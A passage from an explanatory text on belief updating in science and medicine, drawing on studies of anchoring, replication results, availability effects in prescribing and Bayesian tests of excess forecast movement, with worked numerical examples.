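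Doctors were a third less likely to test for a clot when the note mentioned heart failure. Yet over the next 30 days, clots were found equally often whether or not the note mentioned it, according to Respiratory Therapy's *Bias may affect testing for pulmonary embolism*. The mention of heart failure therefore seems to have influenced who got tested, even though it didn't predict who had a clot.

However, the triage staff did not choose their words at random. JournalFeed's *Anchoring does triage information bias our workup* points out that about 44% of the patients in one group had previously been hospitalized with worsening heart failure, against 26% in the other. Such a history is a good reason to suspect the heart again, and a doctor could have found it in the file without reading the triage note. The tests that Ly's team counted also have uses besides finding clots.

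Whether this is "anchoring" depends on the definition. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* reserves the term for giving too much weight to early information, and separates it from changes in how people search for evidence. Ordering fewer tests is a change in how doctors search. The records also show only what doctors did, not how probable they thought a clot was. The study is therefore good evidence that an early label affects care, but weaker evidence about how doctors revise their beliefs.

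### Harsher scrutiny of unwelcome results

Scientists can also protect a belief by finding fault with the evidence against it. In a 1979 experiment, which Benjamin describes, Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty and showed them studies of whether it deters murder. After reading a brief summary of a study, both sides moved towards its conclusion. They then read a full account of the study, including its methods, criticisms and rebuttals. Those who disliked the conclusion now found flaws in the study and returned to their original view, while those who liked it found the same study convincing.

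Scientists also judge evidence partly by whether it agrees with their views. *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) cites two studies that found this. Koehler (1993) found that scientists judge studies to be of higher quality when the results support their views, and Hergovich and colleagues (2010) found that psychologists are more critical of abstracts that report unwelcome findings.

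Some of this is good reasoning. If a thermometer shows 45°C for a healthy-looking child, we should doubt the thermometer. Suppose the physicist is 95% sure of her theory and 80% sure that the laboratory behind the new experiment is competent. A competent laboratory would contradict the theory 2% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. An incompetent one would contradict it half the time either way. When the contradictory result arrives, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence in the laboratory from 80% to 34% and her confidence in the theory from 95% to 73%.

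She goes wrong if she uses the result twice. Once her theory has led her to conclude from the result that the laboratory is probably incompetent, she may weigh the same result again as if she had always thought so. This leaves her at 91%. We can't tell from the quality ratings in Koehler's and Hergovich's studies whether scientists take this extra step, because a Bayesian would also rate surprising results lower.

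Benjamin describes a 1967 experiment by Pitz, Downing and Reinhold in which participants judged which bag poker chips were being drawn from. Many who favoured one bag did not lower their confidence after drawing a chip whose colour counted against it, and some became more confident. Pitz later found that this almost disappeared when people could no longer see their previous answer, so they may have been reluctant to back down from a position they could see recorded. If so, scientists should find it even harder to back down from a position they have published. But another chip experiment found that people ended up with the same beliefs whether or not they had reported them along the way.

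### Psychologists and the replications

Around 2018, teams from many laboratories were repeating well-known psychology experiments with much larger samples. Before the results came out, McDiarmid recorded the beliefs of 1,820 psychologists, from graduate students to professors, who each read summaries of three original findings from a pool of 35. One finding was that Americans, but not people in Hong Kong, expect a rich person to live further north in an imaginary city than a poor one. The original study had 180 participants, and the replication planned for about 2,350.

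For each finding, the psychologists estimated the true size of the effect and the probability that it was trivially small, meaning less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They did not yet know that they would see replications. Between a year and eighteen months later, McDiarmid showed them the replication results and asked the same questions, without reminding them of their earlier answers. The analysis included 1,096 psychologists after dropouts and exclusions.

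The two answers were enough to reconstruct a rough prior for each person. For example, a psychologist might give a best estimate of 0.25 standard deviations and be 85% sure that the effect is more than trivial, meaning above 0.1. If her beliefs follow a bell curve, its standard deviation must be about 0.145. A replication then finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. Bayes' rule averages the two estimates and weights each by one divided by the square of its standard deviation, which gives weights of about 48 for her prior and 400 for the replication. Her new best estimate should be 0.07, and her probability that the effect is more than trivial should fall from 85% to 27%.

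McDiarmid compared this calculation with what people said. The table shows the average probability that an effect was more than trivial. Before the replications, about half the psychologists had also predicted how they would respond to a range of possible results.

| | Before | Predicted by the psychologists | After | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication should lower belief | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
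| Replication should raise belief | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists moved a long way after bad news, and further than they had expected to. But they should have gone further still. In odds, they treated the average disappointing replication as if it had a likelihood ratio of about 4, when the model gives about 31. They treated the average encouraging replication as if it had a ratio of about 2, when the model gives 18. (These ratios are rough, because they come from averages over many people and effects.)

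Surprisingly, the psychologists were slower to gain confidence than to lose it. If they had been protecting famous findings from their own field, they should have been slower to lose it.

McDiarmid looked for self-protection in several other ways and found almost none. When a replication went against an effect, psychologists who had wanted the effect to survive lowered their belief more than others did, mainly because they had started out more confident. Among people with the same initial belief, each extra step on a five-point scale of personal investment left belief only about two percentage points higher. Some psychologists rated the replication's quality before they knew its result. Those with strong faith in the original did not become noticeably more critical after learning the result, although the data can't rule out a small effect. Self-rated expertise in confirmation bias made no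 difference, but people who scored higher on an intellectual humility questionnaire revised slightly more.

### Is distrust of the replication a good excuse?

The model assumes that people trust the replication as a test of the original effect, but a psychologist may reasonably think the new team changed something important. In the study of the imaginary city, for instance, the original participants marked a paper map lying flat on a table, while most of the new participants clicked on an upright screen. The original researchers had warned that this might matter, because people associate "up" with "good".

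Surprisingly little distrust is enough to justify what the psychologists did after bad news. Suppose one of them thinks the replication had a 20% chance of failing for some such reason even if the effect was real. The likelihood ratio then drops from 31 to about 4.4, and she should move from 63% to 28%, which matches the psychologists' average final belief.

The excuse doesn't work when a replication succeeds. To justify stopping at 80%, a psychologist would have to think that a trivial effect had an even chance of producing a successful replication. This is hard to believe when the study had thousands of participants and the researchers had fixed their plan in advance.

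McDiarmid also checked the cases in which people gave the replication the highest possible marks for quality and for similarity to the original. Distrust of the replication should matter least here, and people did come closer to the model, but they still revised their beliefs too little. They ended at 17% after disappointing results, compared with the model's 4%, and at 83% after encouraging ones, compared with the model's 98%.

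Other explanations might account for some of the gap. If people's priors were narrower than the reconstructed bell curves, they should have moved less, but McDiarmid calculates that the curves would have to be almost three times too wide to explain the whole gap. Random error in people's answers can look like conservatism and probably contributes too. However, the measured gap may understate people's conservatism, because many of these psychologists must have guessed that somebody was testing their open-mindedness and may have moved further than they would have in private.

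Commentators have interpreted these results differently. UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021) takes them as a hopeful sign that motivated reasoning is less of a problem than people fear. Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Can scientists change their minds*, note that the revisions fell short but that personal investment did not undermine them. McDiarmid is more worried, because psychologists kept some faith in effects that a replication with 7,000 participants had found to be negligible, and may go on teaching and building on them. Both readings are fair, because the psychologists gave the evidence too little weight but don't seem to have done so out of defensiveness.

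A conference abstract, *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs*, reports the opposite error, that scientists revised their beliefs too much. The 214 scientists took part in one or more of six replication projects and gave their beliefs before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's result, and after seeing everyone else's. When a result was not statistically significant, their belief in the hypothesis fell sharply, and the size of the effect made little difference. This looks like the long-known tendency to trust small samples too much. One laboratory's result is much weaker evidence than the pooled results that McDiarmid's psychologists saw, so both findings could be right, but the abstract gives too little detail to be sure.

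A fixation on significance can also make people revise their beliefs too slowly. Suppose four experiments test a theory, and each has a 50% chance of a significant result if the theory is true and a 5% chance if it is false. If two come out significant and two don't, the likelihood ratio is 28 in favour of the theory, despite the even split, because two flukes in four attempts would be very unlikely. van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies*, gave psychology researchers sets of four results like these and found that many of them underestimated the evidence. (The original abstract said "overestimate"; van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2025) corrected this in *Correction*.) The calculation depends on honest reporting, and the researchers sensibly believed less in a theory when they suspected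 that somebody had tried several analyses until one gave a significant result.

### Error bars on physical constants

Physicists state their uncertainty more precisely than most scientists, and more accurate measurements eventually make it possible to check those statements. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared old measurements and recommended values of quantities such as the speed of light with later, more accurate ones. The true value should fall within one standard error of the estimate about 68% of the time. The later values fell outside the stated uncertainties more often than they should have, and Henrion and Fischhoff concluded that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors.

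In 1941, for example, the American physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern figure is 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated margin.

Overconfidence of this kind slows revision even in someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. In the late 1940s, Louis Essen and A. C. Gordon-Smith measured the speed of light by a new method and got 299,792, give or take 9. If we treat both margins as standard errors, a physicist who trusted Birge's figure should have given it about five times as much weight as the new one and moved only to 299,779. She would look stubborn, but her mistake would be in the prior. If Birge's margin had been a realistic 16, she should have moved to 299,788.

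This fault differs from the one in the bag experiments, though the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. The students in those experiments knew the prior exactly but misused the evidence. A physicist whose error margin is too narrow may use the new evidence correctly and still take years to reach the right value.

### Does science advance by funerals?

The German physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die, without being convinced, and a new generation grows up with the idea. If he was right, the most important revisions in science happen through this turnover, and not through individual scientists changing their minds.

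Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978), in *Planck's Principle*, tested whether a new theory is accepted only after its opponents die. They studied 67 British scientists who were working when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Most of them accepted within a decade that species evolve. The holdouts tended to be older, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted the idea. Biologists took much longer to accept the other part of Darwin's theory, that natural selection is the main cause of evolution.

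In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found more support for Planck by studying what happened to small research fields in the life sciences after the early deaths of 452 leading scientists. The scientists' collaborators published less in those fields afterwards, while people who had never worked with the deceased scientists published 8.6% more. These newcomers' papers drew on different literature and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

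No one in this second study reported their beliefs, however. The newcomers may have held their views for years and stayed away while the star was alive, out of deference or because they expected a poor reception. A field can therefore change direction after a death without anyone changing their mind, and it can keep the same direction for decades even though many people outside it disagree. Planck's remark fits the fields that Azoulay's team studied better than it fits Darwin's contemporaries. McDiarmid compared how much individual scientists changed their beliefs with how much they should have, but neither of these studies did.

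### When a small revision is correct

Most results that seem surprising turn out to be wrong, so a scientist who hardly reacts to one may be reasoning well. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies and reported the results in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015). Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were half as large on average. A psychologist who had doubted every new finding in those journals would have been right more often than one who believed them all.

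The same caution applies to failed repeats. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project*, Etz and Vandekerckhove (2016) calculated likelihood ratios for 72 of the original studies and their repeats. In 64% of the pairs, neither study provided strong evidence for or against the effect, and none of the repeats provided strong evidence that an effect was absent. A failed repeat with a likelihood ratio of 3 against the effect should lower somebody's belief in it from 63% only to 36%. McDiarmid's psychologists had much stronger evidence, so weak evidence can't justify their slow revision.

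The chance of a hidden mistake also limits how far any single study should change anyone's beliefs. In 2011 the OPERA physics team reported that neutrinos sent from Switzerland to Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The gap was six standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in a billion attempts. Suppose, though, that one in a hundred careful experiments contains an unnoticed fault that could create such a gap. The likelihood ratio then can't exceed 100, however small the standard error is. A physicist who had put the odds against faster-than-light neutrinos at a million to one should still have put them at ten thousand to one or more. Most physicists did stay sceptical, and the team later traced much of the problem to a loose cable.

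This kind of doubt should decrease as results accumulate. A second laboratory is unlikely to have the same loose cable, so if it had independently found the same gap, the odds should have dropped to a hundred to one. If a third had found it too, they should have been even. A physicist who still put the odds at ten thousand to one by then would have been revising too slowly.

Laboratories multiply the evidence in this way only if their possible mistakes are independent. The dozens of laboratories in a large psychology replication follow the same protocol, so they share any flaw in it. Adding more laboratories makes the estimate more precise but doesn't address the doubt of a psychologist who thinks there is a 20% chance that the protocol is a poor test. To change her mind, somebody would have to repeat the experiment in a different way, for example by putting the map back on the table.

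## Giving too much weight to the latest news

People often give new evidence extra weight just because it is new. Suppose an epidemiologist doubles her winter influenza forecast after one bad week in October, then halves it after a mild one. She is right to react to both weeks, because influenza spreads from person to person, so a rise in cases this week makes a rise next week more likely. But she changes her forecast too much each time.

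### Memory, order and coverage

One reason people give the latest news too much weight is availability, the tendency to judge how probable an event is by how easily examples come to mind. This is often a fair guide, because common events usually leave more memories than rare ones, but it misleads when an example is memorable because it was recent or frightening. Suppose that 20 of the 20,000 patients in a trial, or 1 in 1,000, had a dangerous reaction to a drug. A doctor who knows this prescribes the drug, and her patient has the reaction. Adding him to the trial's count gives 21 in 20,001, which is still about 1 in 1,000, so she has learned almost nothing about the drug. But she remembers her patient vividly and has never met anyone from the trial, so the risk may seem much higher the next time she considers prescribing the drug.

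People can also give later evidence more weight than earlier evidence, which psychologists call a recency effect. Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent evidence about a fixed fact makes no difference, because the rule multiplies the likelihood ratios and the product is the same in any order.

Base-rate neglect produces a recency effect, because a person's prior includes everything she learned from earlier results. Suppose the geneticist starts at 50%, has α = 0.5, and sees one positive study with a likelihood ratio of 4 and one negative study with a ratio of 1/4. The two should cancel out. If the positive study comes first, her odds rise to 4 to 1. When the negative study arrives, she discounts those odds to 2 to 1 before applying its ratio, and ends at 1 to 2, or 33%. If the negative study comes first, she ends at 67%. At α = 0.6, the average in urn experiments, a result keeps only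 8% of its original weight (in log odds) after five more have arrived.

News coverage can lead people to count one event several times. Suppose an outbreak in one town doubles the odds of a bad winter, and an epidemiologist reads about it in five newspapers. If her prior was 10%, the outbreak should raise it to 18%. If she treats each article as separate evidence, she will double her odds five times and reach 78%. Headlines also give her a biased sample, because editors prefer outbreaks to quiet weeks. AI researchers who follow product announcements face the same problem.

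To separate these errors from learning, we can imagine the person reading the same facts in a table that lists each one once, in no particular order. If she really learned something about a fixed risk, she should learn the same thing from the table.

### Diagnostic expectations

Economists have a formula for overreaction to news. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2015), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, started from representativeness and proposed that people overweight the outcomes that the latest data have made more likely. Suppose a symptom raises the probability of a rare infection from 0.1% to 1%. The infection is still unlikely, but it is ten times likelier than before, so a doctor who thinks in this way will overestimate it. For a numerical forecast, the rule is:

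biased forecast = rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast − previous rational forecast)

The part in brackets is how far the news should move the forecast, and θ is the degree of exaggeration. A forecaster with θ = 0 is rational. The epidemiologist's behaviour fits θ = 1 if she is forecasting hospital admissions and the rational forecasts are as follows:

| | Rational forecast | Her forecast |
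|---|---|---|
| Early October | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After a bad week | 15,000 | 15,000 + 5,000 = 20,000 |
| After a mild week | 12,500 | 12,500 − 2,500 = 10,000 |
| After a week without news | 12,500 | 12,500 |

In the last row, her forecast rises by 2,500 although nothing has happened. The model predicts this reversal because the exaggeration lasts only while the news is new. If a week without news had followed the bad week, her forecast would have fallen from 20,000 to 15,000.

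Researchers can therefore look for overreaction without knowing the rational forecast. They check whether people who have just raised a forecast tend to have raised it too high. After the bad week, the epidemiologist raises her forecast by 10,000, and the new forecast is on average 5,000 too high. A rational forecaster's revisions would not predict her errors. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022), in *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics*, report that individual economic forecasters overreact in this way for most of the quantities they predict.

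Someone who neglects base rates keeps losing what she learned earlier, so a series of uninformative results will move her estimate towards 50%. Someone with diagnostic expectations, by contrast, returns to the right forecast once the news is old.

The formula doesn't specify how long news counts as new. The table uses a week, but an hour or a year would fit equally well. The formula also gives everyone a fixed θ, although people may overreact more when they are unsure. In *Smooth Diagnostic Expectations*, Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) developed a version in which the overreaction depends on uncertainty. Frydman and Frydman make a more basic objection, arguing that the general prediction of overreaction comes from how the economists turned Kahneman and Tversky's idea into an equation. Kahneman and Tversky made separate assumptions in each experiment about what people would find representative.

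### Prescribing warfarin after a patient's bleed

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes by letting blood clots form in the heart. Warfarin makes clots less likely but can cause dangerous bleeding. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) studied what doctors in Ontario did after one of their patients on warfarin went to hospital with a major bleed.

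For each of 530 doctors, the team selected two other patients with atrial fibrillation, the doctor's last one in the 90 days before the bleed and the first in the 90 days after it. The team could then compare each doctor with herself, so a lasting preference for or against warfarin can't explain a change.

The share of patients who received warfarin fell from 48.5% before the bleed to 41.9% afterwards. After adjustment for the patients' risks of stroke and bleeding, the odds of a prescription were 21% lower. Choudhry and colleagues then compared the patients seen before the bleed with patients seen later in the year. The odds were 40% lower between days 91 and 180, 39% lower in the next 90 days, and 28% lower in the 90 days after that. A 40% fall in the odds would reduce a prescribing rate of 48% to about 36%. More than nine in ten patients in the first comparison were at high risk of a stroke,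 so many of those who did not get warfarin probably needed it.

The same doctors prescribed ACE inhibitors, another common heart drug, about as often as before. This makes it less likely that they had become wary of drugs in general or had started to see healthier patients.

The team also studied 704 doctors who had a patient suffer a stroke while not taking warfarin. If doctors overreact to every memorable disaster, these doctors should have prescribed warfarin more often afterwards. Their odds of prescribing it were 5% lower in the first 90 days and 23% higher by the end of the year, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The study would probably have detected a 30% increase, but could have missed a smaller one.

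Choudhry's team suggests that availability may explain the reaction to bleeds, because a bleed that sends someone to hospital is dramatic and easy to remember. But a stroke is also dramatic and memorable, so the team's other suggestion, that doctors avoid the actions they would most regret, better fits the difference in how they react to the two. A doctor may blame herself for a bleed from a drug she prescribed but blame the disease for a stroke. If so, she could prescribe less warfarin without changing her estimate of the risk.

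### Testing for clots after finding one

*The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) used records from American veterans' hospitals, as did the study of triage notes that Ly later led. It analysed 416,720 visits by patients with shortness of breath, treated by 7,370 doctors between 2011 and 2018. The doctors tested 9% of these patients for a pulmonary embolism and diagnosed about 1% with one.

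In the ten days after diagnosing an embolism, doctors tested other patients for clots at a rate 1.4 percentage points higher than in the ten days before (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), a relative increase of about 15%. Doctors did not test more for clots after diagnosing a collapsed lung, and they did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays after diagnosing a clot. Their patients' ages and known risk factors did not change noticeably either.

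Ly found no significant increase over the following 50 days and concluded that the effect did not persist. However, it may have lasted longer than ten days. Each later ten-day estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the first. Testing was also 0.87 points higher in the full 60 days after the diagnosis than in the 60 days before. If the effect had lasted only ten days and patients had arrived at a steady rate, the increase should have been closer to 0.2.

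Ly also cites an earlier study in which doctors ordered more scans immediately after somebody in their practice was accused of injuring a patient, but the increase did not last. The doctors may have been protecting themselves against lawsuits, which are less of a concern in the veterans' hospitals, where patients can't sue doctors for malpractice in civil court.

### Switching methods after a difficult birth

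Singh (2021) examined 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors at two academic hospitals over 21 years. According to UMass Amherst, after a vaginal delivery with complications, such as heavy bleeding, doctors were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to perform a caesarean on the next patient. After a complicated caesarean, they were 0.6 to 2.4 points more likely to deliver the next baby vaginally. The estimates vary with the statistical model, but even the largest is a relative increase of less than 4%.

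The effect was also brief. Li and Colby (2021), in *Physicians’ flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, note that only the immediately preceding delivery mattered. Complications two, three or four patients earlier made no difference, and the effect disappeared when more than 72 hours separated the two deliveries. It was stronger after more severe complications, and it remained when Singh allowed for the doctor's fatigue and workload.

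Li and Colby think both recency and availability may contribute, since the last delivery is fresh in the doctor's memory and a frightening one is easier to recall. They add that a nervous doctor may look for signs that justify switching. She might order an extra test and then find a reason for a caesarean in the result.

The previous patient can also influence a doctor in the opposite direction. In *Path dependency in physician decisions*, Jin, Tang and colleagues found that emergency doctors tend to repeat the treatment decision they made for the last patient. The tendency was stronger when the two patients were similar and when the doctor was tired.

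### Could the doctors have learned something?

Each of these doctors had seen something new, so some change in behaviour may have been justified. Singh accepts that this is hard to rule out, because we usually don't know what would have happened if the doctor had decided differently.

Learning is least plausible as an explanation in the study of births. The average doctor in the data handled 374 deliveries. If 300 of one doctor's deliveries were vaginal and 30 of those had complications, one more vaginal delivery with complications should raise her estimate of the risk from 10% to 10.3%. This might justify a very small shift towards caesareans, but the shift should be almost as large four patients later, because the complication stays in her count.

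Switching could make sense if the next patient had the same medical problem as the last. However, doctors usually see whoever arrives next, and the effect remained when Singh accounted for how similar the two patients were. Li and Colby also report that switching slightly raised the risk that the mother or baby would die, and that doctors who switched more had worse results over time.

Learning could explain more of what Ly found. A doctor who has seen 1,000 breathless patients, 12 of them with clots, should raise her estimate from 1.2% to 1.3% when she finds another, an increase of 8% compared with the 15% rise in testing. Doctors may also have been testing too few patients until finding a clot reminded them of the danger, and Ly could not tell whether the extra tests were excessive. But if testing did return to its old level after ten days, either the rise or the return was probably a mistake,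 because the patients had not changed.

The doctors in Ontario behaved more as if they had learned a lasting lesson. Their reaction lasted a year, so it also fits the diagnostic formula badly unless news can still count as new after that long. A doctor might have learned from a bleed that her clinic monitored warfarin doses poorly, which she could not have learned from a clinical trial. But the trials had already established that the drug prevents strokes, and one bleed adds little to that evidence. A doctor who learns from single outcomes should also learn from a stroke in an untreated patient. So regret seems a better explanation than learning, although only a record of the doctors' probability estimates could settle the question.

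### Movement and uncertainty reduction

When people do state probabilities, Augenblick and Rabin's test can detect excessive changes of mind even if nobody knows how strong the evidence was. It compares two quantities:

- **Movement** is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability.
- **Uncertainty reduction** is the fall in p(1 − p) between the first probability and the last. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, and zero when p is 0% or 100%.

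For a Bayesian, the amount her beliefs move and the amount her uncertainty falls are equal on average. She changes her mind only when she learns something, and what she learns must, on average, bring her closer to certainty.

Suppose a forecaster's probabilities for an event are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and then 0.6. The changes are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.2, so her movement is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.17. Her uncertainty falls by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24, so she has changed her mind a good deal but is hardly more certain than when she started.

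If a forecaster's probability changes from p to q, the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A Bayesian's revisions average zero, so the right-hand side also averages zero, whatever evidence she expects. The same is true over a whole path, because the total is the sum of these steps.

Two tosses of a fair coin provide a check. Someone estimating the chance that both will land heads starts at 25%, where her uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0%, and her movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, she goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, and her total movement is 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so her average movement is 0.1875, which equals the fall in her uncertainty from 0.1875 to zero.

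### Why one path proves nothing

The person watching the coins makes no mistakes, yet her movement is always well above or well below the average. The forecaster who went from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 may also have made no mistakes, since correctly interpreting conflicting evidence with likelihood ratios of 7/3, 2/7 and 9/4 would produce this path.

A single path of beliefs is suspicious only if the person changes her mind a great deal. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a Bayesian starts at 50% on a question that is eventually settled, her movement will exceed 2.07 less than 5% of the time. She would need more than fifty swings of 20 percentage points to reach that total. Very little movement on one question does not prove a bias, because each day's news may justify only a tiny revision, as when a politician wins by avoiding gaffes for hundreds of days.

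Over many questions, the luck averages out. If a Bayesian starts at 50% on 200 independent questions, her total movement should be about 50. The total has at least a 95% chance of falling between 14.6 and 85.4, whatever kind of evidence she receives. Augenblick and Rabin's main test, which uses the average difference between movement and uncertainty reduction, can detect much smaller departures.

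The geneticist's three ways of updating show which errors the test can detect. She starts at 10%, and these are her averages over the possible results of her study:

| How she updates | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Ignoring the base rate | 0.135 | −0.070 |
| Underusing the evidence | 0.003 | 0.014 |

A scientist who ignores the base rate changes her beliefs a lot and on average becomes less certain, while one who underuses the evidence changes her beliefs too little for the certainty she gains.

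Giving new evidence too much weight also causes excess movement, so a positive result doesn't show which error somebody made. The test can't detect a bad revision that starts from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Diagnostic expectations predict overreactions that people soon correct, and Augenblick and Rabin think it is probably better to look for these by checking whether rises tend to precede falls.

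### Excess movement in real forecasts

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The organisers had recruited these forecasters through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, and encouraged them to update often. The movement in their forecasts was 20% greater than their uncertainty reduction.

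Most of the forecasters (64%) showed some excess movement. It was also fairly consistent over time. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

Random error in the reports would also increase movement. But it would explain the whole excess only if a forecaster whose real belief was 50% gave answers that varied around it with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Augenblick and Rabin consider that much reporting error implausible. If people's actual beliefs fluctuated that much for no reason, they would still be departing from Bayes' rule. The organisers paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so carelessness may explain some of the excess.

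Two other sets of forecasts came closer to the Bayesian standard. The baseball forecasts of an algorithm used by the website Fangraphs moved about 7% too little. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved about 5% too much during sports matches, but only about 1% too much when Augenblick and Rabin excluded very small bets. Betting prices combine the opinions of many people with money at stake, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest that this may offset some of the excess movement in individuals' beliefs.

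## Why the same person overreacts and underreacts

Edwards's students revised their beliefs too little after strong evidence and too much after evidence that was almost worthless, so the same people can make both errors. Temperament may therefore not be why the biologist revises a belief too much after three mice and the physicist hardly revises one after a careful experiment. Grether's equation can describe someone who makes both errors by giving them a low c for one task and a high c for another, but it doesn't explain why c changes.

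Most explanations start from the idea that the strength of a piece of evidence depends on several things, and that people respond to some of them more than to others. The explanations differ over what people overlook.

### How striking the evidence is and how much of it there is

Griffin and Tversky (1992) distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) from its weight (how reliable it is). In a letter of recommendation, the strength is the warmth of the praise and the weight is the credibility of the writer. They argued that people pay close attention to strength and too little to weight.

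Their coin experiments let us calculate how much each should matter. If a coin lands on its favoured side 60% of the time, the evidence that it favours heads is:

log likelihood ratio = (share of heads − share of tails) × number of spins × log 1.5

The gap between the shares is the strength and the number of spins is the weight. Doubling either one doubles the result, so a Bayesian treats them as equally important. Suppose instead that somebody judges nine spins correctly but responds only to the square root of the number of spins:

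| Spins | Heads | Correct probability that the coin favours heads | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (100%) | 77% | 89% |
| 9 | 6 (67%) | 77% | 77% |
| 17 | 10 (59%) | 77% | 71% |
| 33 | 19 (58%) | 88% | 74% |

She overreacts to the smallest sample and underreacts to the two largest. She is also more confident after 3 heads in 3 spins than after 19 in 33 spins, although the longer series is stronger evidence.

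In *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1990) used this idea to reconcile Edwards's findings with his own. Edwards's students were too cautious because they saw large samples in which one colour led by a moderate margin. The psychologists who believed in the law of small numbers were too confident because they were judging fairly strong effects in small samples.

The pattern also appeared when people predicted behaviour. Griffin and Tversky asked people to predict how they themselves, and someone they had just met, would act in a series of prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each of two players can cooperate or take advantage of the other. People were overconfident about the other person and slightly underconfident about themselves. A short meeting can leave a strong impression from very little evidence, whereas people have a lifetime of mixed evidence about their own behaviour.

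Tversky acknowledged that outside the laboratory it is often hard to distinguish the strength of evidence from its weight. The theory also has trouble with single observations. One red chip is the smallest possible sample and is 100% red, so the theory predicts that people will overreact to it, but Benjamin found that they usually underreact.

### Neglecting how stable the setting is

The right response to the same observation can also depend on the setting. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) showed people a series of red and blue balls. The balls came from a mostly red urn at first, but the source could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants knew the contents of both urns and the chance of a switch before each draw, and they estimated the probability that the switch had already happened.

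Suppose the first ball is blue. If the urns are 40% and 60% blue and the chance of a switch is 2%, the odds of a switch are 2/98 × 1.5, a probability of 3%. If the urns are 10% and 90% blue and the chance of a switch is 20%, the odds are 20/80 × 9, a probability of 69%. Someone who considers only the ball's colour and says 30% both times overreacts in the stable, noisy setting and underreacts in the unstable, clear one.

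Massey and Wu found that people both overreact and underreact to new evidence. They called the cause system neglect, because people focus on the signal and neglect the system that produces it. If they are right, the same epidemiologist could overreact in an ordinary winter, when weekly counts are noisy and little changes, and underreact at the start of a pandemic.

### The pull towards middling strength

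Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, proposed a more general explanation. People usually know which way a piece of news should move them but not how far. Everyone knows that a good poll improves a candidate's chances, for example, but few people could say by how many points. So they make a rough estimate of how strong the news is and, because they know it is rough, shift it towards the strength of typical news. On average, this gives:

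perceived strength = k × (true strength)^β

A signal's true strength is the absolute value of its log likelihood ratio. If people could estimate strength perfectly, β would be 1. The worse their estimates, the lower β is and the more alike all signals seem to them.

To measure k and β, Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 people online. They described two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. A computer chose a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that it came from each deck. The decks contained 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the proportions awkward to calculate. Augenblick and colleagues estimated k = 0.88 and β = 0.76.

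Suppose the card is a diamond, and diamonds make up 51% of one deck and 49% of the other. The true strength is log(51/49), or 0.040. The perceived strength is 0.88 × 0.040^0.76, or 0.076, which is nearly twice as much. If the decks are 95% and 5% diamonds, the true strength is 2.94 and the perceived strength is only 2.00. The two errors meet at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8:

| Diamonds in the two decks | Correct answer | Answer by the formula |
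|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 51% | 52% |
| 64% and 36% | 64% | 64% |
| 95% and 5% | 95% | 88% |

Overreaction to the weakest signal looks tiny, but it can add up for someone who follows the news every day. The older experiments found so much conservatism partly because researchers had hardly tested the range where people overreact. In the comparable experiments that Benjamin reviewed, a single signal was never weaker than a draw from a 60–40 urn, which is close to the crossover.

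The analysis compared each participant's answers with their other answers, so the results don't come from mixing hasty people with stubborn ones. A simple dislike of saying 50% doesn't explain them either, because 96% of participants said exactly 50% when the two decks were identical. The pattern was stronger in people whose answers were more erratic, as expected if it comes from imprecise estimates.

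This isn't obviously irrational. A person who can't tell exactly how strong a signal is should allow for her own error, and moving a rough estimate towards the average is a sensible way to do so. She falls short of an ideal Bayesian because she can't measure the evidence precisely, but she may still be using her rough estimate well.

### From card decks to basketball and financial markets
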